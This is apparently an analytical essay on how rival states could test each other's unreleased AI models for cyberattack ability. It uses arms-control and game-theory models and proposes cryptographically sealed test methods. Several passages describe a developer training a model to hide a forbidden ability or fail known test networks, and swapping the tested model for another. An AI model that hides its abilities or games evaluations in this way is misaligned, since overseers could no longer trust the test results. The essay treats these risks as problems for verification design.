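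Ehsan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the talks got as far as contracts before the companies dropped them for unknown reasons. He suggests some likely obstacles. A rival with access could learn where a model breaks or use its answers to train a cheaper one. A written warning from a competitor would also increase a company's legal liability if it released the model anyway, as Elon Musk has noted. These are guesses about this deal, but B would recognise all of them.

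The proposed terms allowed much less than A needs. Through a customer interface, a tester can use prompts, scaffolds and automated search, but A wants to fine-tune an unreleased model with its safeguards off. The promise about data would presumably have bound both sides, covering the prompts a host could log and the answers a tester could copy. Between rival states, A could not easily check that B had deleted the logs.

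## What the tester gives away

B has a legitimate reason to keep those logs. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out that a model's owner needs to know that outside testers are keeping to the agreed limits and guarding what they learn. The simplest way to find out is to watch them, but when B checks the logs for signs of distillation, it also sees every prompt the team types.

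Commercial testers face the same problem when they use a company's own interface. Some companies promise certain customers not to store their data, but Bucknall, Trager and Osborne doubt that anyone can verify that they keep this promise. When the makers of ARC-AGI, a puzzle test, tried it on OpenAI's o3 model, they held back their most secret puzzles and used a "semi-private" set, accepting that it might leak.

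What B sees counts as know-how transfer only if B didn't already know it, and it counts for little if B would soon have found it out for itself. B can use the rest to improve its own models, which reduces A's lead, or to prepare a model for the next test, in which case A can no longer rely on the test.

### What B could learn from two weeks of testing

B receives A's prompts as plain text, along with everything its model did in response. If a prompt improves the model's work, B can add it to the model's standing instructions right away. The transcripts may be even more useful. If the model makes fifty attempts at each of ten networks, B gets 500 records of attacks and can train its next model on the successful ones. B's own model wrote them, but it might never have succeeded without A's help. The failed attempts are useful too, because B doesn't have to repeat them.

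How much B learns about the scaffold depends on where it runs. If A installs it on B's computers, B can copy the code. If A keeps it on a separate machine and sends the model only text, B has to work out the design from the messages. That may not be hard when each one arrives with a neat list of the passwords found so far. A scaffold often works with more than one model, so B could use A's with whatever it builds next. (The compute-equivalent gain is one way to put a price on that.)

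The break-in records contain A's most concentrated know-how. To fine-tune a model that never leaves B's data centre, A has to load the records onto B's machines, where B can copy them. The training settings give away less, since B's engineers fine-tune models all the time. The experiments with password-locked models suggest that a few good examples can bring out an ability the model already has, and B's own hackers could probably write such examples. B learns most from A's records when they show an attack that B's hackers don't know how to carry out.

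The practice networks contain specialist knowledge too, and B sees each one as the model works through it. Besides any secret software flaw in a network, its layout may be revealing. Bucknall and colleagues, in their study of cooperation between rivals, note that estimating how much damage AI could do to a country's digital infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure. If A's engineers modelled a practice network on their own power companies, B learns how those companies' networks are laid out.

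B can also use a realistic network, with a program that recognises success, to train its next model, which can practise until it succeeds. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, gives the example of a test of how well a model helps with cyberattacks, which could also help to train that ability.

Finally, B learns what A worries about. It can see which networks A's team tried first, how long the team spent on each and when it stopped. B's planners can use these priorities to decide where to invest, though B can't train a model on them. Some of A's priorities are already public. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 American and Chinese government and company documents and found at least moderate overlap on every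 major category of risk except privacy. But those categories are broad, such as reliability and transparency, and B couldn't learn from them that A's team had spent four days on one brand of industrial controller.

Some of what B learns is useful only for beating the test. Knowing which ten networks A drew won't make B's models much better at attacking others, but it would help B prepare a model to fail on those ten. B wouldn't need software that recognises a test, like Volkswagen's, because, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne observe, AI developers usually know when a test is taking place and keep control of the system throughout.

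### Four risks of working with a rival

Bucknall and colleagues judge each area of cooperation by four risks:

1. Joint work may advance what AI can do everywhere, including harmful things.
2. It may improve the rival's AI relative to one's own.
3. It may expose secrets about other sensitive technology, such as weak points in a country's computer networks.
4. It may give the rival an opening for sabotage, such as planting a hidden way into shared software.

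They see little danger that evaluations will advance AI everywhere, because testers measure a model without improving it. Developers do try to raise their scores on hard tests, but that could be useful if the tests measure safety. Evaluations might expose other secrets if they test for cyberattack skills, but needn't if they test for false or biased answers. The opportunity for sabotage depends on how closely the two sides work together. Writing questions jointly creates little opportunity, but running a test jointly may give each side privileged access to the other's models and testing systems.

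Bucknall and colleagues single out elicitation techniques because sharing them could help a rival catch up. A better prompt makes a model more useful straight away, whereas a better cable for measuring a nuclear explosion doesn't make the bomb more powerful. They add that a numerical test for a dangerous ability could guide anyone trying to build a model with that ability, by showing whether they are making progress.

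The researchers say that improving tests of harmless abilities may not carry this risk, and that general software for running tests, such as Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, probably doesn't either. A and B could therefore share the program that starts each attempt, counts the tokens and records the result, while A keeps its elicitation methods out of it. The researchers based all these ratings on their own judgement of what could happen and didn't measure how much anyone had learned from a joint test.

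RAND is more cautious and suggests it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation altogether. It instead recommends topics such as incident reporting, risk management and the definition of red lines. The United States might learn from China about incident reporting, which all three of China's AI regulations at the time required in some form. If A and B followed RAND's advice, they could agree on what to forbid but not on how to test for it, so there would be no agreed test to trigger the agreement.

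RAND also worries that safer technology encourages riskier use. American officials once decided against sharing nuclear locks with Pakistan partly because they feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it had better control over launches. B might likewise put a model into military service sooner if A's testers had shown it where the model fails.

### Access that reassures a rival also exposes secrets

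In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states spend so much on weapons when both sides would be better off agreeing not to. They argue that fear of cheating can't be the whole answer, because a state can prove its honesty by letting inspectors in. But inspectors also learn things that would help in a war. For example, someone who checks a base for banned weapons may find out how to attack it.

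In their mathematical model, too, a state called A monitors a state called B. Let $\tau$ be the chance that A detects secret arming by B in any one period. It has to be at least $\tau_{\min}$, or B will be tempted to cheat. It can't be higher than $\tau_{\max}$, because beyond that point the inspections teach A so much that A would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the bargain. If A can't see enough from outside, the two can reach an agreement only when

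$$\tau_{\min} \le \tau_{\max}.$$

If inspections revealed only cheating, there would be no upper limit, and the two states could always make a deal, however tempting the weapon.

Coe and Vaynman find the problem in three very different settings. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have shown how weak its forces were. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which spies could count without inspections. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself. These case studies are not a random sample, but the three arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries.

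The American tests of downloaded Chinese models are something like counting warships from outside. A has no such option with B's unreleased model.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, the secrets belong to the state under inspection. Testing an AI model puts the inspector's secrets at risk as well. Let $d$ again be the chance that A's team would find a forbidden ability if B's model had it. A needs $d$ to be above a certain minimum before it can rely on a pass. B will allow only so much access, which puts an upper limit on $d$. A will use only so many of its good methods while B is watching, which adds a second upper limit. The test can reassure A only if the lower of these two limits is above A's minimum.

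According to Coe and Vaynman, how serious the problem is depends on which other secrets are "colocated" with the thing being inspected. A hacking test puts a great many secrets at risk, because A's best testers also attack real networks for its intelligence service. A test of whether a model gives biased answers would put far fewer at risk.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies the argument to AI. His example is an agreement under which the United States and China declare their largest training runs and let each other monitor them. Records that look harmless can reveal a lot when a rival combines them. A series of usage totals might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a list of outages might show how reliable its computers are. A state also has to consider what its rival could later extract from stored records using better AI.

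Daley thinks these problems make each other worse. A state that fears leaks hands over less data. Its rival is then less certain and wants more access, which increases the fear of leaks. Better monitoring technology doesn't necessarily help, because the tools that detect violations also extract secrets.

Daley is writing about computing power, but a model test could go through the same cycle. A keeps its scaffold hidden, B can't reproduce the score and disputes it, and A must then drop the finding or show B more. The logs of an adaptive test also contain much more information than monthly totals of chip use, and B could analyze them again in 2028 with that year's models. Daley wants monitoring that separates the answer about compliance from everything else, which is also the aim of technical schemes for hiding a tester's methods. He says it is still a conjecture that such separation can work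 against a hostile state.

### Skills that take longer to pass on

In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China to see what makes a technology hard to share with a rival on purpose. The same factors should make it harder to give away by accident. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) picks out two factors from his study, the complexity of the technology and the trust between the two sides. The early nuclear locks were simple enough to explain safely. For more complex devices, experts from both countries have to cooperate closely, and each side risks exposing secrets.

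That kind of cooperation takes years to build. RAND notes that American and Soviet experts had a history of contact before the United States shared its locks, and that the lack of such a history impeded cooperation with China and Pakistan even though other circumstances favoured it. Contact also doesn't benefit both sides equally. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that when the two countries began working together after the opening of the early 1970s, China was a latecomer and "eager to learn", while the United States led in every part of the field. A would want its partner to learn from it when teaching nuclear safety, but much less so when testing for cyberattacks.

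By Ding's standard, prompts are like the early locks. "Think step by step" is four words long, and B needs no help to use it. A scaffold takes longer to explain, but B can run its code without understanding it. Judgement is the hardest to pass on, because A's experts might struggle to explain how they know when to give up on an idea after three tries and when to pursue it for two days.

Judgement may be harder to protect here than it was in nuclear engineering, though. B's people don't have to learn it themselves if B can train a model on the logs, which show what A's experts did after every failure. Two weeks of logs from one team may well be too little for that, and they won't include the team's informal conversations. But A can't assume its experts' skills are safe just because they would take years to teach to a person.

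### Does a frozen protocol transfer nothing?

B learns little from a frozen test itself, but it may already have learned something during the months of negotiation beforehand. In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) consider what American and Chinese experts might give away in unofficial meetings. They worry about *proliferation*, the spread of knowledge about building more dangerous systems, and about *unintended capabilities disclosure*, in which participants reveal, against their government's wishes, how capable their country's systems are. Some participants may do this deliberately to build trust. Others may do it by accident, because it is hard to discuss which research a country is funding without hinting at what it can already do.

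B can learn about A's own models from what A proposes. If A suddenly insists on raising the token limit from 5 million to 50 million, B may suspect that A's models start to succeed somewhere between those limits, though AISI has already published similar results. A faces the same test next month, so if A objects to one of the ten networks, B may suspect that A's model would take it over.

Refusals can reveal even more. Suppose B proposes a method that relies on a certain type of software flaw. Beforehand, B thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that A's intelligence service has such a flaw. If A would refuse the proposal 80 per cent of the time when it has one and 10 per cent of the time when it doesn't, a refusal raises the probability to

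$$\frac{0.2\times 0.8}{0.2\times 0.8+0.8\times 0.1}\approx 67\%.$$

A can prevent this by refusing just as often when it has nothing to hide. B would then learn nothing from a refusal, but A would reject four in five of these proposals, including harmless ones that would have improved the test.

Guest and Williams still think the two countries could safely discuss quite a lot, including red lines and general lessons about testing. Their list of lower-risk topics includes technical details of testing only for abilities that could help a misaligned AI evade oversight. A and B's annexes on breaking into networks go well beyond that.

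The finished protocol can transfer know-how too, because it gives B's developers a target. B gets the practice networks, the scaffold and a scoring program, and for two years it could use them to improve its models' forbidden ability as well as to hide it. A frozen protocol could therefore transfer more know-how than two weeks of adaptive testing would, since in adaptive testing B sees each network only when A's team gets to it. Drawing the networks from a hidden pool would remove much of this difference.

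B could build practice networks itself, so A gives away only the knowledge it put into its own networks. A could measure that transfer at home before signing by training one copy of an open model on the protocol's annexes and another on the same amount of public material, then testing both on fifty unfamiliar networks. If the first copy gained control of twelve and the second eleven, A could probably stop worrying about the annexes. If the scores were twenty-five and eleven, the annexes would be giving B much better training material than it could get from public sources.

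To check how much the negotiations revealed, A could give one group of its researchers the full record of the talks and another only published papers, and ask both to guess which methods A had held back. If the first group did no better, the talks probably hadn't revealed much. B's intelligence analysts might be better at guessing than A's researchers, so the result would be a minimum estimate of what B could learn.

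### Does adaptive testing transfer much?

The opposite worry, that adaptive testing gives away a lot, is also somewhat overstated. AISI's published list already covers most of what A's team tried in its first trial. Fine-tuning is common practice, so B learns nothing from discovering that A fine-tunes models, though it may learn a good deal from the particular records.

Companies also publish many of their testing methods. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a workshop's proceedings, reports that AI companies are often willing to release research on evaluations because they regard safety research as separate from performance research. That separation is doubtful for elicitation, as the prompt "think step by step" shows. Know-how also crosses borders through ordinary science. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American and Chinese researchers collaborate more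 than those of any other two countries. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in China introduced residual networks, a design that greatly advanced the field.

B would also discover some of A's private methods on its own. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers will probably find most of the same technical secrets as American researchers eventually, so secrecy may only delay them. But it argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress at the leading companies speeds up.

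RAND gives no rate of rediscovery, and the answer depends heavily on it. If B has a 10 per cent chance each month of finding a given method, it will find about half of such methods within seven months and 72 per cent within a year. If the chance is 2 per cent, finding half takes nearly three years. The rate surely varies between methods. A scaffold may not stay exclusive for long, because strong models can now build good ones after seeing a small sample of the questions, as the experiment with GPT-5.4-mini showed. But break-in records from a secret operation might never turn up anywhere else.

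Watching A succeed can also speed up B's search. Once B's model has taken over five networks, B knows that five is possible, even if A has hidden every prompt. Its engineers would then keep searching when they might otherwise have given up.

A little evidence suggests that hosts don't automatically learn everything from a test. After the Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR, tested one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the testers find more if it had known the details of their "clever and well-designed" approach. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne quote this remark to argue for closer collaboration, but it also suggests that Anthropic hadn't worked out the approach during the test. However, Anthropic was a friendly host and may not have tried, whereas B would assign people to study the logs.

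A could estimate the rediscovery rate by keeping a dated list of its private methods and checking every few months which ones others had published. If thirty out of forty became public within a year, A would gain little by keeping most of its methods secret. The count would miss methods B had found but kept private, so the true rate would be higher.

A would also need to know how much B could do with the methods it saw. Daley recommends testing what a monitoring system leaks before relying on it, including what a rival could learn by repeating queries or combining the results with other data. For an adaptive test, A could rehearse on an open model and give the complete logs to one team of hackers but not to another of similar skill. Both teams would then work on a different model and a new set of networks. If the team with the logs took over many more networks, A would have a rough measure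 of what B could gain. A should repeat the comparison with a model trained on the logs, since B may learn more that way than by having people read them.

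## When a method that is revealed by use is worth using

Even if A ran all of those trials, it would still have to decide before every test whether its team should use a secret method on B's computers. Using the method would teach A more about B's model, but A might never be able to use it again, while holding it back could lead A to pass a dangerous model. Game theorists studied a general form of this choice during the Cold War, and political scientists later studied it for cyberattacks. Neither group was writing about AI tests, so applying their models to A and B is an extrapolation.

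### Two games and one secret

Between 1965 and 1968, Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns studied the dynamics of arms control negotiations and reported their results to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The Nobel Prize committee's background paper for Aumann's 2005 economics prize describes the question they faced. Should a player with private information exploit it now and risk revealing it, or conceal it and gain more later?

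One of their examples, as presented in Renault's *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (2018), fits a simple story about A and B. Suppose A tests a model from B every three months and has two methods, X and Y, only one of which works on B's models. A knows which, while B thinks the odds are even. Before each test, B has time to prepare its model against one method. A scores 1 if it uses the working method and B has prepared for the other, and 0 otherwise. B loses whatever A gains.

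The first table below applies if X works and the second if Y works. The rows are A's choices (X, then Y), and the columns are B's (prepare for Y, then prepare for X):

$$G^a=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad G^b=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

After each test, both sides see what the other chose, but B doesn't learn the score.

If there were only one test, A would use the working method and B would have to guess, so A would score 1/2 on average. But if A does this every time, B sees which method A chose in the first test and prepares for it from then on. A scores nothing after that, and its average over a long series falls to 0.

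A does better by tossing a coin to choose between X and Y, so that its choices don't reveal which method works. A then uses the working method half the time, and B, still guessing, has prepared for the wrong method in half of those cases, so A averages 1/4. Over a long series, A can't guarantee a higher average.

In a short series, the informed player can do a little better. Jacquemet and Koessler (2011), in *Using or Hiding Private Information?*, calculate that its best average is 0.375 for two rounds, 0.333 for three and 0.307 for five. With two or three rounds, it gets this average by hiding the secret until the last round and then using it. So if A and B's agreement has a known end date, A's last test is likely to be its toughest.

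Jacquemet and Koessler also had people play this game for money. The informed players couldn't hide their secret completely, and in five-round games they averaged 0.265. Players in the same position who had no secret averaged 0.210, so the information was still worth having. A's testers may also find it hard to leave a working method unused.

### How much of the secret to use

Hiding everything is best in this example but not in every game. Aumann and Maschler showed that, in general, the informed player gets the best long-run average payoff by revealing a chosen part of the secret, which may be none or all of it, and then ignoring the rest.

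In symbols, let $p$ be the probability B gives to the first table, and $u(p)$ the average A can be sure of if it ignores what it knows. The long-run value of the game is

$$v_\infty(p)=\operatorname{cav}u(p)=\max\Big\{\sum_s\lambda_s u(p_s)\;:\;\sum_s\lambda_s p_s=p\Big\}.$$

Here the $p_s$ are the beliefs B might hold after seeing A's choices, and the weights $\lambda_s$, which add up to 1, are their probabilities. The function $\operatorname{cav}u$ is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below $u$. In the example, $u(p)=p(1-p)$ is already concave, so A gains nothing by revealing anything, and at even odds it gets 1/4.

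Renault gives another pair of tables in which revealing everything and revealing nothing both yield 0 in the long run, but revealing a little yields 1. The informed player picks a row at random at the start, with a 75 per cent chance of picking the one that suits the true table, and plays it forever. The opponent ends up 75 per cent sure which table is the true one. A tester might similarly use a method that hints at its best one.

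The example is too favorable to A in one respect. In a test on B's own computers, B would see the score. A can score only by using the working method on a model that B hasn't prepared for it, so B would learn from A's first point which method works and could then prevent A from scoring again. A can therefore score at most once, and has to decide when.

### Stealth, persistence and stakes

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, study that decision for secret ways into a rival's computers, including software flaws that nobody else knows about. A's most valuable testing method may be exactly such a flaw. They adapted their model from Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, which deals with double agents, cracked codes and other secrets that a government may lose by using them. Three quantities matter:

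- *Stealth*, $S$, is the chance that a method will still work next year if its owner uses it now.
- *Persistence*, $P$, is the chance that it will still work next year if its owner keeps it.
- The *stakes* are what using it would be worth today. The owner knows today's stakes and how often high and low stakes come up, but not when they will.

The best policy is to set a threshold $T$ and use the method whenever the stakes $s$ reach it. Let $G(T)$ be the average stakes on those occasions, and let $w$ be the value today of a gain of 1 next year. The method's total value $V$ is then

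$$V=\Pr(s\ge T)\,\big(G(T)+wSV\big)+\big(1-\Pr(s\ge T)\big)\,wPV.$$

The first part covers years in which the owner uses the method and the second covers years in which it waits. Solving for $V$ gives

$$V=\frac{\Pr(s\ge T)\,G(T)}{(1-wP)+\Pr(s\ge T)\,w(P-S)}.$$

Suppose each year's stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, with $w=0.9$, $P=0.8$ and $S=0.4$. If A uses the method only at stakes of 3 or more, it does so two-thirds of the time and gains 4.5 on average with each use. The value of this policy is $3/(0.28+0.24)$, or about 5.77. Using the method every year gives 5.47, and waiting for a 6 gives only 2.94. The best threshold is 3, though 2 is almost as good.

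There is a quicker way to see why. Using the method now brings in $s$ but lowers its chance of surviving from $P$ to $S$, which costs $w(P-S)V$. In this case the cost is $0.9\times0.4\times5.77$, or about 2.08, so A should use the method for a 3 but not quite for a 2. The same formula shows how the threshold moves when one quantity changes:

| Persistence | Stealth | Possible stakes | Use the method at |
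|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3 or more |
| 0.95 | 0.4 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4 or more |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | Any stakes |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | Any stakes |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 | 8 or more |

A method is more valuable if it is more likely to keep working while unused (persistence) or after use (stealth). Higher persistence raises the threshold of stakes at which the owner should use the method, while higher stealth lowers it. Waiting is also more worthwhile when very high stakes arise on rare occasions. If the stakes never change, as for a thief selling stolen card numbers, the owner should use the method immediately and keep using it until it stops working.

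Axelrod and Iliev compare the model with four real cases, two of which show the contrast best. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, relied on four secret software flaws. They judge that it probably wouldn't have stayed usable for long, and its designers had made it hard to detect, so under the model the best choice was to use it right away, as its owners apparently did. In 2010, China abruptly stopped exporting rare-earth minerals while Japan was holding a Chinese trawler captain. Japan released him within three days, but it and other countries then invested in other sources of supply. China had used up its leverage in a fairly small dispute, when it could probably have kept it for years.

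These cases are weak evidence for the model, because Axelrod and Iliev estimated stealth, persistence and stakes after the fact. A University of Kent blog post objects that the model's users must guess some probabilities and measure things that nobody can measure. That's fair, and A shouldn't use the formula to pick a date. The formula is more useful for working out which methods A would keep back, and rough guesses may be enough for that.

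### What A's team would leave at home

For a secret software flaw, stealth and persistence both favour waiting. The flaw's stealth in a test is close to zero, because B would be reading the logs. Axelrod and Iliev cite research in which attacks using unknown flaws lasted 312 days on average, but those victims weren't expecting an attack. They report that other people independently rediscovered only 3 to 5 per cent of the flaws in two web browsers over three years, which suggests a persistence close to 1. Persistence is probably lower today because AI models can now search software for flaws. Axelrod and Iliev expect it to fall as people put more effort into the search.

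The stakes of a routine test are also low. A secret method is worth using only if it might change the verdict. If B's model has already taken over four networks with published methods, the flaw adds nothing, and if the model can barely scan a network, the flaw probably won't help it take over three. A's intelligence service could instead use the flaw to spy on B, or save it for a war. With a stealth of 0, a persistence of 0.99 and possible stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32, A should use the flaw only when the stakes are 32.

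Adaptive testing between rivals is therefore also likely to underestimate what a model can do. The researchers who broke most of twelve published defences with adaptive attacks had no reason to hold anything back, and they planned to publish what they found. A's team would use its second-best methods, so it would be less likely to find a forbidden ability than its skill suggests. Adaptive testing would still add something to a frozen protocol, but less than experiments among friendly researchers imply.

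A low score shouldn't reassure B either. Axelrod and Iliev warn governments not to judge their own weaknesses by what they see when stakes are low or moderate, since an attacker may be waiting for higher stakes. If A's team gets two networks out of B's model in a routine test, B has learned little about what A could do with that model in a crisis.

A has less reason to save a method that B will soon find for itself. At a rediscovery rate of 10 per cent a month, persistence is only 0.28, and A should use the method in the next test even with zero stealth and stakes spread evenly from 1 to 6. At 2 per cent a month, A should wait for stakes of 3 or more. So A's team should bring its newest scaffold, which others will probably match before long, and hold back the secret flaw.

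A and B could try to make holding back less attractive. Axelrod points out that governments can sometimes stage a treaty so that the stakes stay fairly even, which leaves no single moment worth saving a surprise for. He meant surprises that break a treaty, such as an attack during a staged withdrawal. A and B could similarly test every advanced model on the same terms instead of holding one decisive test, though this wouldn't lower the value of the flaw in a war. Raising stealth would also help. Sorin, in a review of Aumann and Maschler's *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, notes that a player whose moves are hidden can use information without revealing it. Sealing the methods is meant to let A do this.

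### Where the models fit badly

Axelrod and Iliev assume that the owner of a secret knows today's stakes. A often won't know them, because they depend on how dangerous B's model is, which the test is meant to find out. A's team can partly solve this problem by starting with methods it doesn't mind losing and using a secret one only if the early results look worrying.

The stakes in Axelrod and Iliev's model also don't depend on what the rival does, but B decides when to submit each AI model. B could wait until A has used up a good method on one AI model before submitting a more dangerous one. Axelrod and Iliev acknowledge that their model covers only one side, and suggest extending it to two rivals who can each attack and learn.

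Aumann and Maschler's main result depends on A knowing what B believes. *A 2-Person Game with Lack of Information on 1½ Sides* (Sorin and Zamir, 1985) shows that the result no longer holds when the informed player is unsure what the other believes. A is in that position because it can't tell whether B has already guessed its methods. B also has secrets, such as how it prepared its model. Renault explains that when both players have secrets, there may be no single long-run average payoff that one side can guarantee itself and the other can hold it to. The figure of 1/4 therefore illustrates how much A loses by revealing a secret, but doesn't predict how well A would do.

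The most important assumption in the two-table game is pure conflict, meaning that B loses whatever A gains. But B's government may be just as alarmed as A's to learn that B's new model is over the red line. If B then fixes the model, both states are safer.

A shared benefit makes A more willing to use its method. In the worked case, A uses it at four of the six possible levels of stakes. If the benefit always adds 1 to the stakes, A should use it at five. The model also leaves out the risk that B will copy the method and turn it against A. If that risk takes 2 off the original stakes, A should use the method at only three levels.

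Sorin's review describes Aumann, Maschler and Stearns's work on games in which both players can gain. Even when cooperation would be better for both, it can fail because the players lack information, don't trust each other and are able to cheat. A has more reason to use its secret flaw if it expects B to fix or withdraw the model. If it expects B to train the model to hide the ability better, A will probably keep the flaw to itself.

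## Sealing the methods before the test and disclosing them afterwards

A would use better methods if B couldn't observe them. A *sealed method* is one that A fixes and records before the test but hides from B, either until an agreed moment or permanently. To seal its methods, A needs a record that it can't change later, which is easy to make using mathematics. A also needs somewhere to run the methods where B can't read them, which is much harder because A's team has so far worked on B's computers, where B can log every prompt.

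### When to open the seal

A and B could choose any of five moments for A to reveal its methods. Except in the first row, the table assumes that the methods stay hidden while the test runs.

| Moment of disclosure | What B can check | What B learns | How well B can prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | Everything, including by rehearsing | Every method on the list | Fully |
| Straight after it | The result, by reading the methods and repeating the run | Every method A used | Not for this test, but fully for the next |
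| A year later | The same, but only after a year | Every method A used, though it may have found some already | Not for any test during that year |
| Only if A alleges a breach | Failed tests, but not passed ones | Nothing but the score while its models pass | Only after a failure |
| Never | At most, that a sealed program ran and gave the reported score | The score | Only by guessing |

The first row is the frozen protocol. Further down the table, B gets less to copy but also less to check.

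The value of a year's delay depends on how fast B finds methods by itself. At a rediscovery rate of 10 per cent a month, A's disclosure gives B only the 28 per cent of methods that it hasn't already found. At 2 per cent a month, it gives B about 78 per cent, which is nearly as harmful to A as disclosure on the first day. During that year, either B has to keep a model out of use because of a result it can't check, or A has to let B use a model that failed.

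Having A disclose its methods only after it alleges a breach looks like the best compromise. When B's model passes, B has no reason to dispute the result and little need to see A's methods. However, A might conceal a failed test so that it doesn't have to reveal a method. A and B can prevent this by having the test machine send the score to both at once.

### A sealed test from start to finish

A sealed test under that rule could go like this:

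1. A puts its prompts, scaffold, fine-tuning data, budgets and scoring rules in a file, computes a short code from the file and gives B the code.
2. B computes a fingerprint of its model's weights and gives that to A.
3. A public random number picks ten practice networks from a pool of 300, which A has sealed in the same way.
4. The test runs on machines where neither side can read the other's files.
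5. Both sides receive the score.
6. If the model has failed, A opens its file. B computes the code again and checks that it matches the one from the first step.
7. B repeats the run, using A's methods on the model with the recorded fingerprint.

The code in the first step is a *commitment*. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019) explain in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* that a commitment has to be *hiding*, so that B can't work out the contents from the code, and *binding*, so that A can't later produce different contents that fit the same code.

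A toy version needs only a pocket calculator. Suppose A numbers its methods from 10 to 99 and wants to seal method 17. It appends four random digits, 5283, to make 175,283. It squares that number, divides the square by 9,973 and gives B the remainder, 9,799. To open the seal, A reveals 175,283 and B repeats the calculation to check that the remainder matches.

The random digits hide A's method. Every method gives 9,799 for at least two choices of digits, so B learns nothing from the code. Without the digits, B could do the sum for all ninety methods and see which one gave A's code.

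That is also why the toy isn't binding. Method 23 with the digits 5121 also gives 9,799, so A could use method 17 and later claim it had used method 23. Real commitments rely on a *cryptographic hash function*, which turns a file of any length into a fixed-length code and gives a very different code if the file changes even slightly. With a 256-bit code, finding two files with the same code by brute force would take about $2^{128}$ attempts, or more than $10^{38}$.

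Hash functions can become insecure over time. Researchers produced two documents with the same code under SHA-1, an older function, though experts had expected this for years. Philippe and colleagues suggest that each side propose a function it trusts and that the two sides combine them. The combination is secure if either function is, so neither side has to trust the other's function.

The fingerprint in the second step protects A if B submits one version of a model for testing and releases another. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne warn that a developer might do this, and note that an identifier can show which version is which without revealing anything about the model. But A also has to see the fingerprint of the model B later releases. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the released model in secure hardware that reports the model's fingerprint, so A would need some access long after the test.

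### Opening one envelope at a time

Philippe and colleagues designed their scheme for North Korea. The United States had asked for a complete list of nuclear sites at the start of any deal, and North Korea had reason to fear that the list would be used to choose targets if the talks collapsed. Under the scheme, North Korea would commit to the whole list on the first day and reveal it site by site as the talks progressed.

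The researchers divide the country into a grid of 151,200 points. Each point gets an entry that describes the site there or records that there isn't one. A computer turns each entry into a code, then combines the codes in pairs to make new codes until one is left, forming a *hash tree*. North Korea would hand over only this top code. To open one entry later, it would disclose that entry and about 18 other codes, which are enough to recompute the top code but reveal nothing about any other site.

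The tree also helps expose omissions. If American intelligence suspects a secret site, the United States can name the coordinates, and North Korea has to show whether it declared anything there. If it declared nothing, inspectors visit the site.

A could give each method and each practice network its own place in a tree, so that it can open one without opening the rest. Suppose A seals twelve methods and one of them gets B's model to take over four networks. A opens that method and keeps the other eleven sealed, along with the 290 networks that the draw didn't pick. This could protect much more of A's know-how than a delay would, because B never sees the unopened methods.

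Other arms control researchers have developed similar ideas. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a system in which each side can challenge the other's past commitments and see selected parts of its inventory. *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, suggests that a state could commit to a limit on the number of missiles in its silos and then show that certain silos are empty. Public random numbers would determine which silos are checked, and satellites would photograph them. The third step of A and B's test borrows this random draw so that A cannot choose the networks that suit its case.

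A commitment can show that North Korea hasn't changed its list, but inspectors still have to visit the sites to check whether the list is true. Similarly, B can be sure that the file A disclosed is the one it sealed, but not that A used the methods in it or that those methods were fair.

### What B has to rule out

Suppose A reports that B's model took over four networks. B may suspect that A invented the result, or that the model had help, for example from a person who typed the difficult commands. A built the practice networks, so it could also have hidden their passwords in the scaffold.

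B can check for invented results by repeating the run, if the two sides have agreed how close the second score must be. One failed repeat proves little, since honest runs can differ by chance. B can also feed the record of a successful attempt back through its model and compute how likely the model was to write each line. Commands that a person typed would often stand out as unlikely.

Passwords hidden in the scaffold will work just as well when the run is repeated, so somebody has to read the scaffold to find them. This is the main reason A can't keep its methods secret for ever, even with perfect hardware. A secure enclave could prove that the sealed program ran and gave a score of four, but B would not know whether the program had cheated. Control runs inside the enclave would help, though B would have to trust that A had set those up fairly too.

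Bucknall, Trager and Osborne call the general difficulty the *mutual privacy problem* and define it with sets. Let $P_A$ be what A wants to keep private and $R_A$ what A requires from B, and define $P_B$ and $R_B$ in the same way. The two sides have a mutual privacy problem when

$$P_B\cap R_A\neq\varnothing\quad\text{and}\quad P_A\cap R_B\neq\varnothing.$$

Each side needs something the other wants to hide. A needs to run B's unguarded model, and B needs to know what A did with it.

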